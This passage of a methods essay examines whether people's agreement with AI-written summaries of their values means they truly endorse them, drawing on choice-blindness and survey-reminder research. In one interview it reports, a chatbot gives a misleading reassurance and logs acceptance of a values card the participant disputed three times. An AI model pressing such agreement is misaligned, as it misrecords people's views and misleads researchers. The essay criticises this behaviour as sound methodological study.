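# Checking whether people really endorse a restated position: planted alterations, blind re-elicitation, delayed retests and case comparisons

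## Why agreement with a restated position is weak evidence

Feedback elicitation is a way of finding out what a person values. A researcher or a language model collects the person's answers to some questions, writes them up as a general position and asks whether the person agrees with it. A general position is easier to apply than separate answers to cases nobody asked about, and the person's agreement is supposed to guarantee that the position is still theirs. The researcher hopes to obtain reflective endorsement, which is a person's agreement, after consideration, that a stated position is their own and one they stand by.

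People say yes to a restatement of their position for several reasons, some of which have little to do with its accuracy. Experiments since 2005 have shown that people often accept as their own an answer they never gave.

### What a "yes" can hide

Suppose researchers are studying when it is right to break a confidence. A participant, Anna, reads 20 short cases in which somebody has learned a secret and must decide whether to pass it on. For each case she gives a case verdict, a judgment about one concrete situation, which here is either "may tell" or "must keep quiet". She allows telling in eight cases. In six of these, the secret conceals a danger to somebody's life or health. In the other two, a friend's spouse is deceiving them, and nobody is in danger. A language model reads the verdicts and writes: "You may reveal a secret only to prevent serious harm to someone." Anna says, "Yes, that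 is my view." The sentence is now an endorsed summary, a general statement of a person's position that a researcher or model wrote and the person accepted.

The summary fits 18 of Anna's 20 verdicts, and she may have missed the other two. Twenty cases are more than most people keep in mind, and the summary reads well and is mostly right, so she may recognise the gist and not recheck the cases about deceived friends.

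Anna may also have noticed the difference and let it pass. She reads "serious harm", thinks of the friends, decides that the sentence is close enough, and agrees because she is tired, polite, or unsure whether the researcher wants that kind of objection. In this case, Anna knows what she thinks but the researcher doesn't.

Or the summary may have changed her mind. Perhaps she finds the principle attractive and would now tell the two confidants to keep quiet. Her "yes" is then sincere and true of her current view, but a researcher would be wrong to take it as a report of the view behind her 20 verdicts. This change may not be a problem, since seeing one's verdicts summarized as a principle and revising those that do not fit is arguably what reflection is for. But she may equally have accepted the summary because it was well phrased, and the researcher cannot tell which happened from her "yes"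 alone.

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, recorded how quickly such a shift can happen. Their 20 participants chatted with a chatbot for about a month and filled in a 57-item questionnaire on their values. A language model then answered the same questionnaire for each participant, using only the chats, and explained its answers. One man had rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. The model answered 2, with the explanation that he did not really think about it, although the subject had simply never come up in his chats. He read this and agreed, saying, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues class this as automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output. But another participant, after comparing the two sets of answers, concluded that she had misread some of the survey questions and that the model had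 understood them better. A person who abandons an earlier answer after feedback may therefore be correcting a mistake.

### A system that relies on agreement: the moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) used feedback elicitation to build a target for training language models. They recruited 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. A GPT-4 chatbot then interviewed them about what they would pay attention to in answering it. The system condensed the interview into a "values card" with a title, a one-line summary and a short list of things to attend to. Participants could ask for changes until they were satisfied with the card.

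Participants then read generated stories about a fictional person who moves from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. If a majority thought so, the researchers drew a link between the two values' cards. The cards and links form the "moral graph", which had 85 values and 100 links in this study. The median participant took 15 minutes to complete the whole process.

Everything in the graph depends on people recognising the cards as their own, and the evidence that they did so consists of what they said when asked:

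- In a follow-up survey, 89.1% felt well represented by the process.
- Participants saw their own value beside two neighbours in the graph, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% agreed that its position was fair. (An appendix gives 89% as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the wiser one ahead of their own, which is a different question.)
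- Participants whose opening message was a political or religious slogan were as likely as anyone else to report that their values expressed what they cared about.
- When the researchers merged similar cards, 95% felt that the merged card represented them well.

Software used a prompt to compare each new card with those already in the pool. If it classified two cards as holding the same value, the participant saw the existing card, which came from someone else's interview. The last figure, acceptance by 95%, may mean that the matching was very good, but we would also expect it if participants accept most reasonable cards they are shown.

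A test of whether the values carry over to new situations is open to a similar doubt. Participants chose, from a mixed set, the cards they thought wise to apply to their question. They chose cards written for that question 38.2% of the time and cards written for the other questions 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values generalise, but the rates would also be this close if the cards were too general to belong to any one question. The researchers report no altered cards, no second interview with the card out of view, no delayed retest and no comparison of a person's card with their verdicts on cases.

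The paper prints one interview in full. The participant opposed abortion on religious grounds, and the resulting card, "Religious Adherence", was about helping users adhere to their religious beliefs. The participant first answered "Yes exactly", but immediately added that the user had to be a Christian, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own. The chatbot replied that the card concerned the participant's personal values and would not guide conversations with all users, which was a strange assurance because the cards feed a shared target for training. Asked whether the card was now satisfactory, the participant said "No." After one more assurance the answer became "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked the participant for submitting the value, although the card had not changed. This participant compared the restatement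 with their own view and stated the difference three times, but the procedure still recorded an acceptance.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a successor paper from the same institute, presents the moral graph again on the strength of the 2024 results. It also warns that when a description of someone's values grows out of a long dialogue with an AI system, the user's satisfaction may reflect successful elicitation or subtle manipulation, "with no clear way to tell the difference". Edelman and colleagues direct this warning at methods that store values as free text, and they expect structured formats such as the values card to resist distortion better. They may be right about slogans, which the card format screens out. It is less clear why the format should help with Anna's problem, since a well-formed card can still describe somebody else. They list telling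 genuine moral assistance from subtle manipulation among their open questions.

Such systems can use tests other than agreement. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) describes a protocol in which a language model helps write a person's moral profile from their play in role-playing games. The same person then makes decisions in new scenarios, and the profile's quality is measured by how accurately it predicts those decisions.

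### How often people accept the opposite of what they said

People do not reliably notice when a restatement of their position is wrong. The evidence comes from research on choice blindness, the finding that people often do not object when someone shows them, as their own, an answer or choice they did not give. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported the first such experiment in 2005. They asked people to choose between photographs of two faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that participants caught only 13% of the swaps at the time and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had not made. In Wu's own study of 50 people rating AI responses, 91% of swapped choices went undetected.

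Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested whether moral opinions are more stable than a passing preference between strangers' faces. They approached 160 volunteers, aged 17 to 69, in a park and asked each to rate 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). Of these volunteers, 81 rated general moral principles and 79 rated statements on concrete issues then prominent in the Swedish media, such as whether the state should be allowed to monitor e-mail and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

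The questionnaire was two pages on a clipboard. On the first page, a lightly glued paper slip carried some of the statements and covered reversed versions of them. When the volunteer folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and stayed there. When the volunteer turned back to the first page, the ratings were unchanged, but some now stood next to statements with the opposite meaning. For example, "forbidden" had become "permitted". The experimenter asked the volunteer to read out and discuss three answers, two of which belonged to reversed statements, and summed up each one in the form "so you do agree that...?" This is a small-scale version of feedback elicitation, in which a person gives an answer, hears it restated and has the chance to object.

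Hall and colleagues defined a correction broadly. It counted if a volunteer changed the rating or supposed that they had misread the question the first time. Volunteers who let a reversal pass got further chances in the debriefing, where the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions and finally demonstrated the trick. Anyone who then claimed to have felt that something was wrong could point out the statement and have it counted. Of the 320 reversals, the researchers dropped 36 in which the volunteer had chosen the midpoint of the scale, where a reversal changes nothing, and 13 in which the trick failed.

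| Type of statement | Corrected on reading | Claimed in the debriefing | All corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral principles | 33.8% | 10.6% | 44.4% |
| Concrete issues | 48.6% | 1.4% | 50.0% |

(The paper also prints a row for both groups together, but its parts, 41.3% and 4.4%, do not add up to its total of 47.2%, so the separate rows are the ones to use. The running text gives 8% where the table has 10.6%.)

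Half or more of the reversals therefore went undetected, and 69% of the volunteers accepted at least one. Indifference does not explain this, because the original ratings in the undetected cases averaged 2.8 or 7.2, depending on the side of the scale, so a typical undetected reversal moved a person's rating by 4.4 points. Volunteers with more extreme ratings corrected reversals more often, but 31.4% of the reversals of endpoint ratings still went undetected, even though these turned complete agreement into complete disagreement or vice versa. People who described their moral convictions as strong were no better at detecting reversals than the rest.

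Asking for reasons did not expose the error either. Three raters, who did not know the original answers, judged which side each transcribed explanation supported. Counting only unanimous judgments, 53% of the volunteers argued at least once for the opposite of their original position. A designer who asks "and why do you think so?" to confirm a "yes" can therefore expect good arguments even from people who have just accepted a reversal. Arguing for the reversed position may also change people's views, since Hall and Johansson's Choice Blindness Lab reports that false feedback about past choices can change later preferences.

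The more likely people are to accept a wrong restatement, the weaker their "yes" is as evidence that a restatement is right. In this experiment, people accepted between 50% and 56% of statements that meant the reverse of what they had answered. Even if they had accepted every accurate statement, a "yes" would have been only about twice as likely after an accurate restatement as after a reversed one.

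Some of the volunteers may have noticed the change and kept quiet. Hall and colleagues doubt that this accounts for much. They had told people that there was no time limit and that nobody would judge their opinions, everyone is used to ticking a wrong box now and then, and those who had missed a reversal seemed truly surprised when they learned of it. Their reply is reasonable, though judgments of surprise are subjective. A researcher who has only the recorded answer can't tell whether someone missed the change or noticed it and said nothing.

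It is uncertain how far the rates apply to someone like Anna. The volunteers in the park had a strong reason to trust the form, because it was their own and had their own marks on it, whereas Anna knows that a model wrote her summary and may read it more critically. But the volunteers had rated nearly the same sentence minutes before, and the change completely reversed its meaning. Anna is seeing her principle for the first time, and its fault is an omission affecting two cases in 20, so it would be surprising if the fault were easier to catch.

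Some evidence also suggests that people judge a statement more accurately when nothing marks it as theirs. In one part of their study, Yun and colleagues asked participants to rate how much answers a model had written in their name resembled them, without revealing which answers were meant to match them and which were meant to be their opposite. On questions participants had supplied themselves, answers based on their chats averaged 4.83 out of 6, and the "opposite" answers averaged 2.27. The ratings mix content with tone of voice, and a few people gave high marks to both kinds of answer. Still, participants could mostly recognise a position that was not their own, which suggests that part of the problem with feedback elicitation is that it presents a single statement and calls it the person's view.

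### Two meanings of "manipulation check"

A study of feedback elicitation should therefore measure whether its participants are checking what they agree to. It would be natural to call this a "manipulation check", but in experimental psychology that term usually means a test of whether a treatment took effect. In a typical example, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) asked participants whether they had noticed an AI summary among their search results. About 20% gave an answer that did not match what they had been shown, and the researchers repeated their main analyses without those 387 people. Someone who overlooks the summary has arguably not received the treatment, so it makes sense to check the results without them.

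Here, a manipulation check tests whether people compare a restatement with their own view before agreeing to it. The researcher deliberately alters the restatement and sees whether the person objects. The check is meant to detect people who miss the alteration, so excluding them would make the sample look far more careful than it was. "Planted alteration" is a less ambiguous name for the altered restatement.

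### Four safeguards

Planting alterations is one of four safeguards, which a study would use in this order:

- **Blind re-elicitation** asks Anna for some of her verdicts again before she has seen any summary or any of her earlier answers, and so measures how much her answers vary without feedback.
- **Planted alterations** put deliberately changed statements among the accurate ones shown back to her, and so measure how often she objects when a restatement is wrong.
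- **Comparison with case verdicts** sets the summary she endorsed against her judgments of concrete cases, preferably held-out cases whose verdicts the model did not use in writing it, and so can expose a misfit such as the two deceived friends even if she never mentions it.
- **A delayed retest** asks for her position once more, days or weeks after the feedback and again without showing her the summary, to find out whether the view she endorsed is one she still holds.

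## Asking again before showing people their earlier answers

In blind re-elicitation, Anna judges her 20 cases, does something else for a while, and then judges some of them again, all before anyone has given her a summary of her view. She may make a mistake, waver over a close case or reconsider an earlier verdict, but nobody has suggested an answer to her. If her verdicts later conflict with the summary, part of the conflict will come from her own inconsistency, so the researcher needs to know how often she disagrees with herself.

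### Why both askings come before the feedback

Once Anna has read a summary saying she would reveal a secret "only to prevent serious harm", we can no longer measure how much her verdicts vary without it. She may change a verdict because of the summary or because she would have wavered anyway, and she may repeat one only because the summary reminded her of what she had said. Later tests can't recover the baseline because she will already have read the summary.

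Researchers who survey the same people year after year have long dealt with this problem. In independent interviewing, the interviewer asks the question each time without mentioning the earlier answer. In dependent interviewing, the interviewer first reminds people of their last answer and then asks about their current situation. People who answer without a reminder tend to report more change than has occurred, as Jäckle and Eckman (2016) explain in *On the accuracy of measuring change with dependent interviewing*. Lynn, Jäckle and colleagues (2012) found in *The impact of questioning method on measurement error in panel survey measures* that reminders reduce this spurious change in reports of welfare benefits.

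But people also accept reminders that are wrong. Eggs and Jäckle (2015), in *Dependent Interviewing and Sub-Optimal Responding*, used a data-processing mistake in a German survey to study this. Interviewers told 393 heads of households that they had been receiving unemployment benefit at the time of the last interview, and asked how long it had continued. They had actually reported that the benefit had ended, but 69.9% did not contradict the reminder.

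Eggs and Jäckle could link 354 of the households to official records. The reminder was true for 74 of them, because their earlier report had been mistaken, and 91.9% of these households accepted it. It was false for the other 280, of which 64.3% accepted it. Households were therefore only 1.4 times as likely to accept a true reminder as a false one. In a similar American case, 610 people heard the opposite of what they had last reported, and only a third corrected it.

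In Germany, people were more likely to accept the false reminder when the facts were harder to remember. Among those whose benefit had ended one to three months before the earlier interview, 80.4% accepted the reminder, compared with 48.2% of those whose benefit had ended at least 14 months before it. Laziness does not seem to have been the cause, since signs of low motivation elsewhere in the interview did not predict acceptance.

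These reminders concerned year-old facts, and the question asked for a date without inviting a correction, so the rates may not apply to moral verdicts. In a survey of who receives a benefit, steadier answers may be worth the risk. In a study of endorsement, however, the researcher wants to measure how unsteady the answers are, and a reminder would hide that.

### Choosing, disguising and spacing the repeated cases

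Researchers rarely have time to repeat every question, and their choice of which to repeat affects the result. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated six pairs of patients in every session. They designed three easy pairs, on which almost everyone would agree, and three hard ones, on which people would split. People hardly ever changed their answers to the easy pairs, so a study that repeated only those would have found its participants almost perfectly consistent.

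Eight cases drawn at random from Anna's 20 would give a fair estimate of her consistency. But the draw would include both cases about deceived friends only 15% of the time, and her summary will fail to fit her verdicts on those two. Before deciding which cases to repeat, the researcher may look at Anna's first verdicts, without showing them to her, and add any cases that look like exceptions. The estimate should exclude these added cases, because a verdict that looks odd is more likely than the others to be a slip.

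The repeated case should be the same in substance but hard to recognise. Boerstler and colleagues swapped the left and right positions of the two patients and shuffled the order of their characteristics. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong presented moral dilemmas as short stories in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022). When they repeated a story, they gave the characters new names of the same gender, ethnicity and length. Anna's cases could be repeated with both new names and a new order.

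Rewording a case further is risky, because it may become a different case. *Moral framing effects within subjects*, by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, tested the same people under different framings to examine four types of framing effect, in which wording alone shifts a judgment. The answer format matters too. *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, found in six studies that how people are asked can reverse their judgment of which of two actions is morally better. If Anna chooses between "may tell" and "must keep quiet" the first time, she should have the same two options the second time.

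The researcher wants the respondent to forget her first answer before being asked again, and twenty minutes is too short for that. Rettig, Blom and Höhne (2023), in *Memory Effects*, asked 1,858 members of a German online panel two questions about the environment and, some 20 minutes later, asked them to reproduce their answers. In 60.8% of cases, they picked the same point on an 11-point scale. Some of these matches came from luck or an unchanged opinion, so Rettig and colleagues compared people who said they remembered their answer with people who said they did not. The first group was right 63.9% of the time and the second 44.0%. The difference of 20 percentage points approximates the share of answers that memory could affect. People reproduced answers at either end of the scale 85.2% of the time, which suggests that verdicts with only two options may also be hard to forget.

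*Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys* (Rettig and Struminskaya, 2023) found that after four months only 29% of answers matched and the difference had shrunk to 7 points. It cites an older Dutch study in which about 40% matched after two weeks. It also cites evidence that telling people to repeat their earlier answers, or not to, hardly affects consistency, so an instruction to "judge each case afresh" can't replace a long delay.

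A gap of a week or two would therefore be better than one sitting, though it gives people more time to really change their minds. If there can only be one sitting, the best filler is probably more cases of the same kind, because the Dutch study also found that people recalled their answers less often when they had answered questions on similar topics in between. Boerstler and colleagues filled most of each 60-pair session with randomly generated patients, and added two attention checks in which a transplant would shorten one patient's life.

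### From disagreement to an error rate

Suppose that Anna has a settled view of each case, and that each answer she gives departs from it with probability e, independently of her other answers. This e is her response error. Her two answers to a case differ when exactly one of them departs from her view. Either the first does and the second does not, with probability e(1 − e), or the reverse, with probability (1 − e)e. Together:

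probability that two answers differ = 2e(1 − e)

If people give different answers to 18% of repeated cases, then 2e(1 − e) = 0.18 and e = 0.10. In general, for an observed disagreement d, e = (1 − √(1 − 2d))/2. Disagreement of 50% gives e = 0.5, which is equivalent to answering by coin toss.

With e = 0.10, we would expect two of Anna's 20 verdicts to depart from her settled view, and her summary fails to fit exactly two. From a single round of verdicts, the deceived friends could be an exception she believes in or a pair of slips. Asking her about both cases again makes it much easier to tell which. If she really thinks that both confidants must keep quiet, the chance that she answers "may tell" for both cases in both rounds is 0.1 to the fourth power, or one in 10,000.

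Eight repeated cases are too few to estimate Anna's own e well, however. Someone with an e of 0.10 has about a one in five chance of giving the same answer both times on all eight cases. Eight repeats from each of 100 people would give a much better estimate for the group, placing e between roughly 0.08 and 0.12, or in a slightly wider range if some people are more erratic than others. It is also better to calculate e separately for easy and hard cases and then average the results, because applying the formula to the overall disagreement rate underestimates e when error rates differ.

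The psychologist Michael Birnbaum has developed a family of "true-and-error" models that relax the assumptions. They were made for choices between gambles, but they suit moral verdicts equally well. They allow people to hold different true views, and each problem to have its own error rate. Take one of the deceived-friend cases, and let p be the share of participants whose true view is "may tell". If everyone judges the case twice, the expected shares are:

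- "may tell" both times: p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²
- one answer of each kind: 2e(1 − e)
- "must keep quiet" both times: pe² + (1 − p)(1 − e)²

If the observed shares are 57%, 18% and 25%, then e = 0.10 and p = 0.70. Only 66% of all the answers were "may tell", so a simple count would have understated the share of people who hold that view. Mixed answers should also be equally common in either order. If many more people move from "keep quiet" to "tell" than the other way, something other than random error happened between the askings.

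People may slip more often in one direction than the other, in which case each true view needs its own error rate. Asking twice is not enough to estimate these rates, because it gives only two independent shares for three unknowns. *Dominance and transitivity* (Birnbaum, 2023) fitted a model with two error rates per problem to data from 220 people who judged each problem four times.

The models can also separate error from a change of mind. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency to test models of risky decision*, assume that a person keeps the same true preference within a block of trials but may change it between blocks. Researchers must therefore ask each question at least twice in each session. Suppose answers differ in 18% of pairs within a session and in 26% of pairs from different sessions. Let c be the share of true views that changed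 between sessions. Answers differ 18% of the time where the view stayed the same and 82% of the time where it changed. So 0.26 = 0.18(1 − c) + 0.82c, which gives c = 0.125, or one view in eight.

This calculation counts any change of mind within a session as error. Also, if people remember their answers for an hour but not for a week, they will look more consistent within a session than between sessions, and the model will show changes of mind that never happened.

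### How often people differ from themselves on moral questions

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five, then asked them again six to eight days later. People rated each act on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66. Almost half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint to the opposite side. Over half of the participants changed sides on at least one dilemma. If we treat the ratings as yes/no answers, 14% disagreement gives an e of about 0.08.

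Some of these people might have thought about the dilemmas during the week and changed their minds for good reasons. To test this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked a third time, another week later, and analysed the answers of 241 people. A reasoned change should have lasted, but people who had changed a rating once were more likely than others to change it again. The simple error model predicts this pattern because, when two answers differ, either one is equally likely to be the slip, so the third answer has an even chance of differing from the second. Only 16.2% of the participants said they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking or talking about it, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the changes.

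In the kidney study, how consistently people answered depended on the case. In the larger of its two experiments, Boerstler and colleagues analysed 52 people who took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the easy pairs but only 86% to 88% of the time on the hard ones, and only five of the 52 never varied. On every hard pair, the unusual answers took longer than the usual ones, so haste was not the reason. People's answers varied most when their other choices suggested that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority.

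Boerstler and colleagues call the remaining 12% to 14% "instability". This is e, the share of answers that differ from a person's usual one. Two answers from the same person would disagree more often, about a fifth of the time. Putting 14% into the formula as the disagreement rate would therefore give an e of 0.08 instead of 0.14.

The newest of these studies, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), had many more participants. It analysed 404 people who had completed three to five sessions on kidney allocation, with six repeated pairs of patients appearing twice in each session. Average instability, measured in the same way, ranged from 6% to 20%, and was lowest when only one characteristic favoured one patient and all the rest favoured the other. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and found that a person's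 models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. Some people came to rely on fewer characteristics as the study went on. They may have been tired, or they may have been working out what mattered to them, and it isn't possible to tell which from the choices alone.

General principles do not appear to be more stable than verdicts on cases, so stability gives little reason to favour summaries. Rehren's *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* compared sacrificial dilemmas with two questionnaires on morality and found similar stability on three measures.

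A designer can therefore expect an e close to zero for plain cases and between 0.1 and 0.2 for close ones. But the close cases matter most, because they show where a person draws the line. In Anna's summary, the line is at serious harm, and whether that is right depends on verdicts such as those about the deceived friends.

### What the repetition costs

Eight repeats at half a minute each take Anna four minutes, plus whatever comes in between. When the repeats are spread over several days, people drop out. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, 1,227 participants passed the attention checks, 404 of them completed three sessions, and 132 completed all five. Those who stay are probably more conscientious than those who leave, so their error rate may understate that of the whole group.

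Asking twice may also change the views it is meant to measure. After Anna has said twice that a friend may be told, she may feel more committed to that verdict and resist a summary she would otherwise have accepted. *Panel Conditioning in Difficult Attitudinal Questions* (Binswanger, Schunk and Toepoel, 2013) is somewhat reassuring. It compared experienced survey respondents with novices and found that the novices answered "don't know" more often, but it found no systematic difference in the preferences people expressed. However, it studied experience with surveys in general, not the effect of stating the same view twice in quick succession.

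Researchers can measure the effect directly with a Solomon four-group design, which the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed in 1949. In this design, only some of the people who receive a treatment, and only some of those who don't, take the first test. In feedback elicitation, everyone has to give a first set of verdicts because the summary is based on them, so the researcher randomises who is asked a second time. All participants judge the cases once more at the end. The percentages below are invented for illustration.

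| Group | Second asking before feedback | Sees the summary | Final verdicts that fit the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 84% |
| B | Yes | No | 80% |
| C | No | Yes | 90% |
| D | No | No | 80% |

Groups B and D don't differ, so the second asking did not by itself move people's verdicts towards or away from the summary. Seeing the summary raised the fit by 10 points among people who had judged the cases only once (C minus D), but by only 4 points among people who had judged them twice (A minus B). The second asking therefore hardened people's views, reducing the summary's effect by 6 points. To detect hardening caused by the first asking, the researcher can leave a few randomly chosen cases out of each person's first round and compare the final verdicts on those cases with the final verdicts of people who judged them in the first round.

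The drawback is that estimating a difference between two differences as precisely as a simple effect of feedback takes four times as many people. A small study may do better to use few repeats and accept some uncertainty about hardening.

### Mistakes that people make twice

Response error doesn't show why people's answers vary. Political scientists have argued about this for decades, as Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) recount. Some think people hold conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever come to mind. Others think people have definite opinions, which look unstable because the questions are ambiguous. If Anna's answers vary because a case leaves out whether the friend already suspects something, the remedy is to rewrite the case. If they vary because she feels torn, a clearer case will not help, and any summary that gives her a firm rule will misdescribe her.

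Blind re-elicitation also misses every mistake that people make the same way each time. If Anna takes "may tell" to mean that the law allows it, when the researcher means that it is morally acceptable, she will give the same wrong answers in both rounds, and her e will be close to zero. The same is true if she twice gives the answer she thinks the researcher wants to hear, or twice overlooks the decisive detail of a case. The error model treats slips as independent, but these are not, so more repetitions would only make her look more reliable. Asking her to explain in her own words what a few of the cases say, and what the two answers mean, would reveal such misunderstandings and take only a few minutes.

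## Planting altered statements as catch trials

After two rounds of verdicts, the researcher knows how consistently Anna answers, but not how carefully she reads what somebody else has written about her. Planted alterations test this by serving as catch trials. If Anna is comparing each statement with her own view, she should object to the deliberately wrong ones.

The hit rate, h, is the share of altered statements that people object to, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the share of accurate statements that they object to. A study needs both, because someone who objects to every statement has a perfect hit rate without checking any of them. Published hit rates range from below 10% to above 80%. Differences in study design probably account for much of this spread, so a researcher can't simply use a rate from another study.

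### What to alter

The simplest thing to alter is a single answer. Suppose Anna judged that someone "may tell" a bus company about a driver's blackouts, and the researcher shows her this case with the answer "must keep quiet". The altered answer is wrong only if her original answer matched her settled view. If her answers depart from her settled view 10% of the time (e = 0.10), and either view was equally likely beforehand, then after a single answer there is a 10% chance that the alteration has corrected a mistake. If she gave the same answer in both rounds, the chance is e²/(e² + (1 − e)²), which is 1.2%, or 5.9% for a close case with an e of 0.20. It therefore makes sense to alter only answers that people have given twice.

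A researcher can also reverse the wording of a statement, as in the Swedish park experiment. Altering the reason behind a verdict is less well tested, because researchers studying choice blindness have mostly altered the answer and left people to supply the reason. But a summary written by a language model may well include reasons, and a study that relies on those reasons should plant a few false ones.

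Feedback elicitation asks people to endorse a whole principle, so the whole principle is the most relevant thing to alter. The nearest evidence comes from studies that falsified an overall score. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues asked people during Sweden's 2010 election campaign how they meant to vote and had them rate 12 statements on which the two coalitions disagreed. While 113 of them filled in the form, the experimenter prepared a second set of answers favouring the other side and stuck it over theirs. This altered 6.8 of the 12 answers on average. Participants explained about four altered answers each and corrected 22% of them. They and the experimenter then counted which coalition their answers favoured. For 92% of participants the count favoured the other side, and all of them accepted the result as their own.

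*Depolarizing American voters* (Strandberg, Olson and colleagues, 2020) added a comparison with true scores. In New York, in the week of the first presidential debate of 2016, the experimenters asked 122 people to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, such as "trustworthy", by marking a line between the candidates' pictures. For 69 of them, the experimenters secretly moved most of the marks towards the middle. These people corrected only 12% of the altered marks they discussed. The experimenters then told all the participants which category most of their marks fell into (Clinton, Trump or "open-minded") and asked why. Of the people with altered marks, 94% justified their score, compared with 90% of the 53 controls, whose scores were true. The fact that someone justified a score was therefore no reason to think it more likely to be right.

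Some of the falsified scores were true, because a quarter of that group had already given mostly neutral answers. The percentages are also slightly uncertain. Two judges had to agree that a person had justified the score, but their reported agreement was 75%, which is lower than either percentage, so the calculation may have left out disputed answers. Because "open-minded" is a compliment, Strandberg and colleagues suggest that people might have reacted differently to being called "wishy-washy".

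In both studies, the false score was also the sum of answers that people had just left uncorrected. Anna should therefore see an altered principle on its own, not after a series of altered verdicts that support it. It should also be no more flattering than the accurate version, and the same model should write both in the same style so that she can't identify the altered one by its wording.

### How far to move it

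There is only weak evidence that people notice large changes more often than small ones. In the Swedish election study, Hall and colleagues moved answers by an average of 36 mm along a 100 mm line, and found that the alterations people corrected were no larger than those they accepted. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) had 88 people rate how sympathetic they found various faces, then moved some ratings by three points on a ten-point scale. People noticed 41% of the changes that crossed the midpoint and 37% of those that did not.

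The extremity of the original answer seems to matter more. In *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Strandberg, Hall and colleagues, 2019), 118 people rated 12 political statements on a tablet and then explained six of their ratings aloud. Software had moved three of the six to a random point on the opposite side of the scale, and people corrected 58% of these. Extreme answers usually have to move further to reach the other side, so the researchers separated extremity from distance by counting only the distance moved beyond the midpoint. Extremity clearly predicted correction, while distance had a smaller effect that may have been close to zero. The stated importance of the issue and people's stated confidence added little. Similarly, *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (2014) reports that adolescents immediately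 noticed 11% of alterations on matters highly relevant to them and 10% on matters of low relevance.

The kind of change may matter more than its size. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2018), in *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, showed 119 people films of minor crimes and asked them to pick the culprit from a line-up or say that he was not there. Two days later, everyone had to explain their decisions about four culprits, and for two of the four the researchers presented a face that the person had not picked. The odds of noticing were 1.9 times as high when the person had picked nobody as when they had picked a different face. In an earlier field study by the same group, people missed 12% to 18% of changes from nobody to a face and 71% to 82% of changes from one face to another.

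Anna has a fair chance of noticing a reversal, such as "may tell" changed to "must keep quiet". A model that misdescribes her is more likely to drop an exception or to write "serious illness" where she would have said "serious harm". A hit rate based only on reversals would overstate her chance of catching these faults. Using only verdicts that she gave twice adds to the overstatement, because people probably remember their firmest views best. A better test would include both complete reversals and smaller changes that conflict with only two or three of her 20 verdicts, as her real summary does, with h reported separately for each.

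### Inviting objections

Hit rates vary almost fivefold even among studies of political opinion. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments from Argentina's 2015 presidential election, both modelled on the Swedish experiment. The table also includes these two.

| Study | How people could object | Altered answers put to each person | Hit rate |
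|---|---|---|---|
| New York 2016, on paper | While explaining answers aloud | about 3 | 12% |
| Sweden 2010, on paper | While explaining answers aloud | about 4 | 22% |
| Argentina 2015, on paper | While explaining answers aloud | 2 to 3 | 40% |
| United States 2016, online | Told to check each answer, with an "edit" button | 5 | 41% |
| Argentina 2015, online | Asked if they would like to change the answer | 2 | 45% |
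| Sweden, on a tablet | While explaining answers aloud, with a "change" button | 3 | 58% |

The two American studies used the same 12 traits. In the online study, 405 people read that question order can influence answers and that they should take a second look. They then reviewed their answers one by one, after the software had moved five of them towards the middle. Strandberg and colleagues suggest several reasons why these people made so many more corrections than the New Yorkers. People may suspect an error more readily on a website than on paper. Defending an answer aloud, as the New Yorkers did, may commit people to it. The online study took place only days before the election, when more people had made up their minds, and its instructions may have prompted participants to look for mistakes. The studies differed in all four respects, so any of these explanations may be right.

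The lowest rate comes from a task used in training language models. Wu asked each of 50 people to compare 20 pairs of AI responses and pick the better one. After four of the choices, the next page displayed the rejected response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. People detected 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 detected none. This figure may be low partly because the study counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote explicitly that this was not the response they had selected. Criticising the response did not count, there was no button for objecting, and the form rejected justifications that were too short. Someone with a vague sense that something was wrong had to either dispute the selection in writing or write something plausible and move on. In 34.5% of cases, the justification fitted the response that the person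 had originally chosen.

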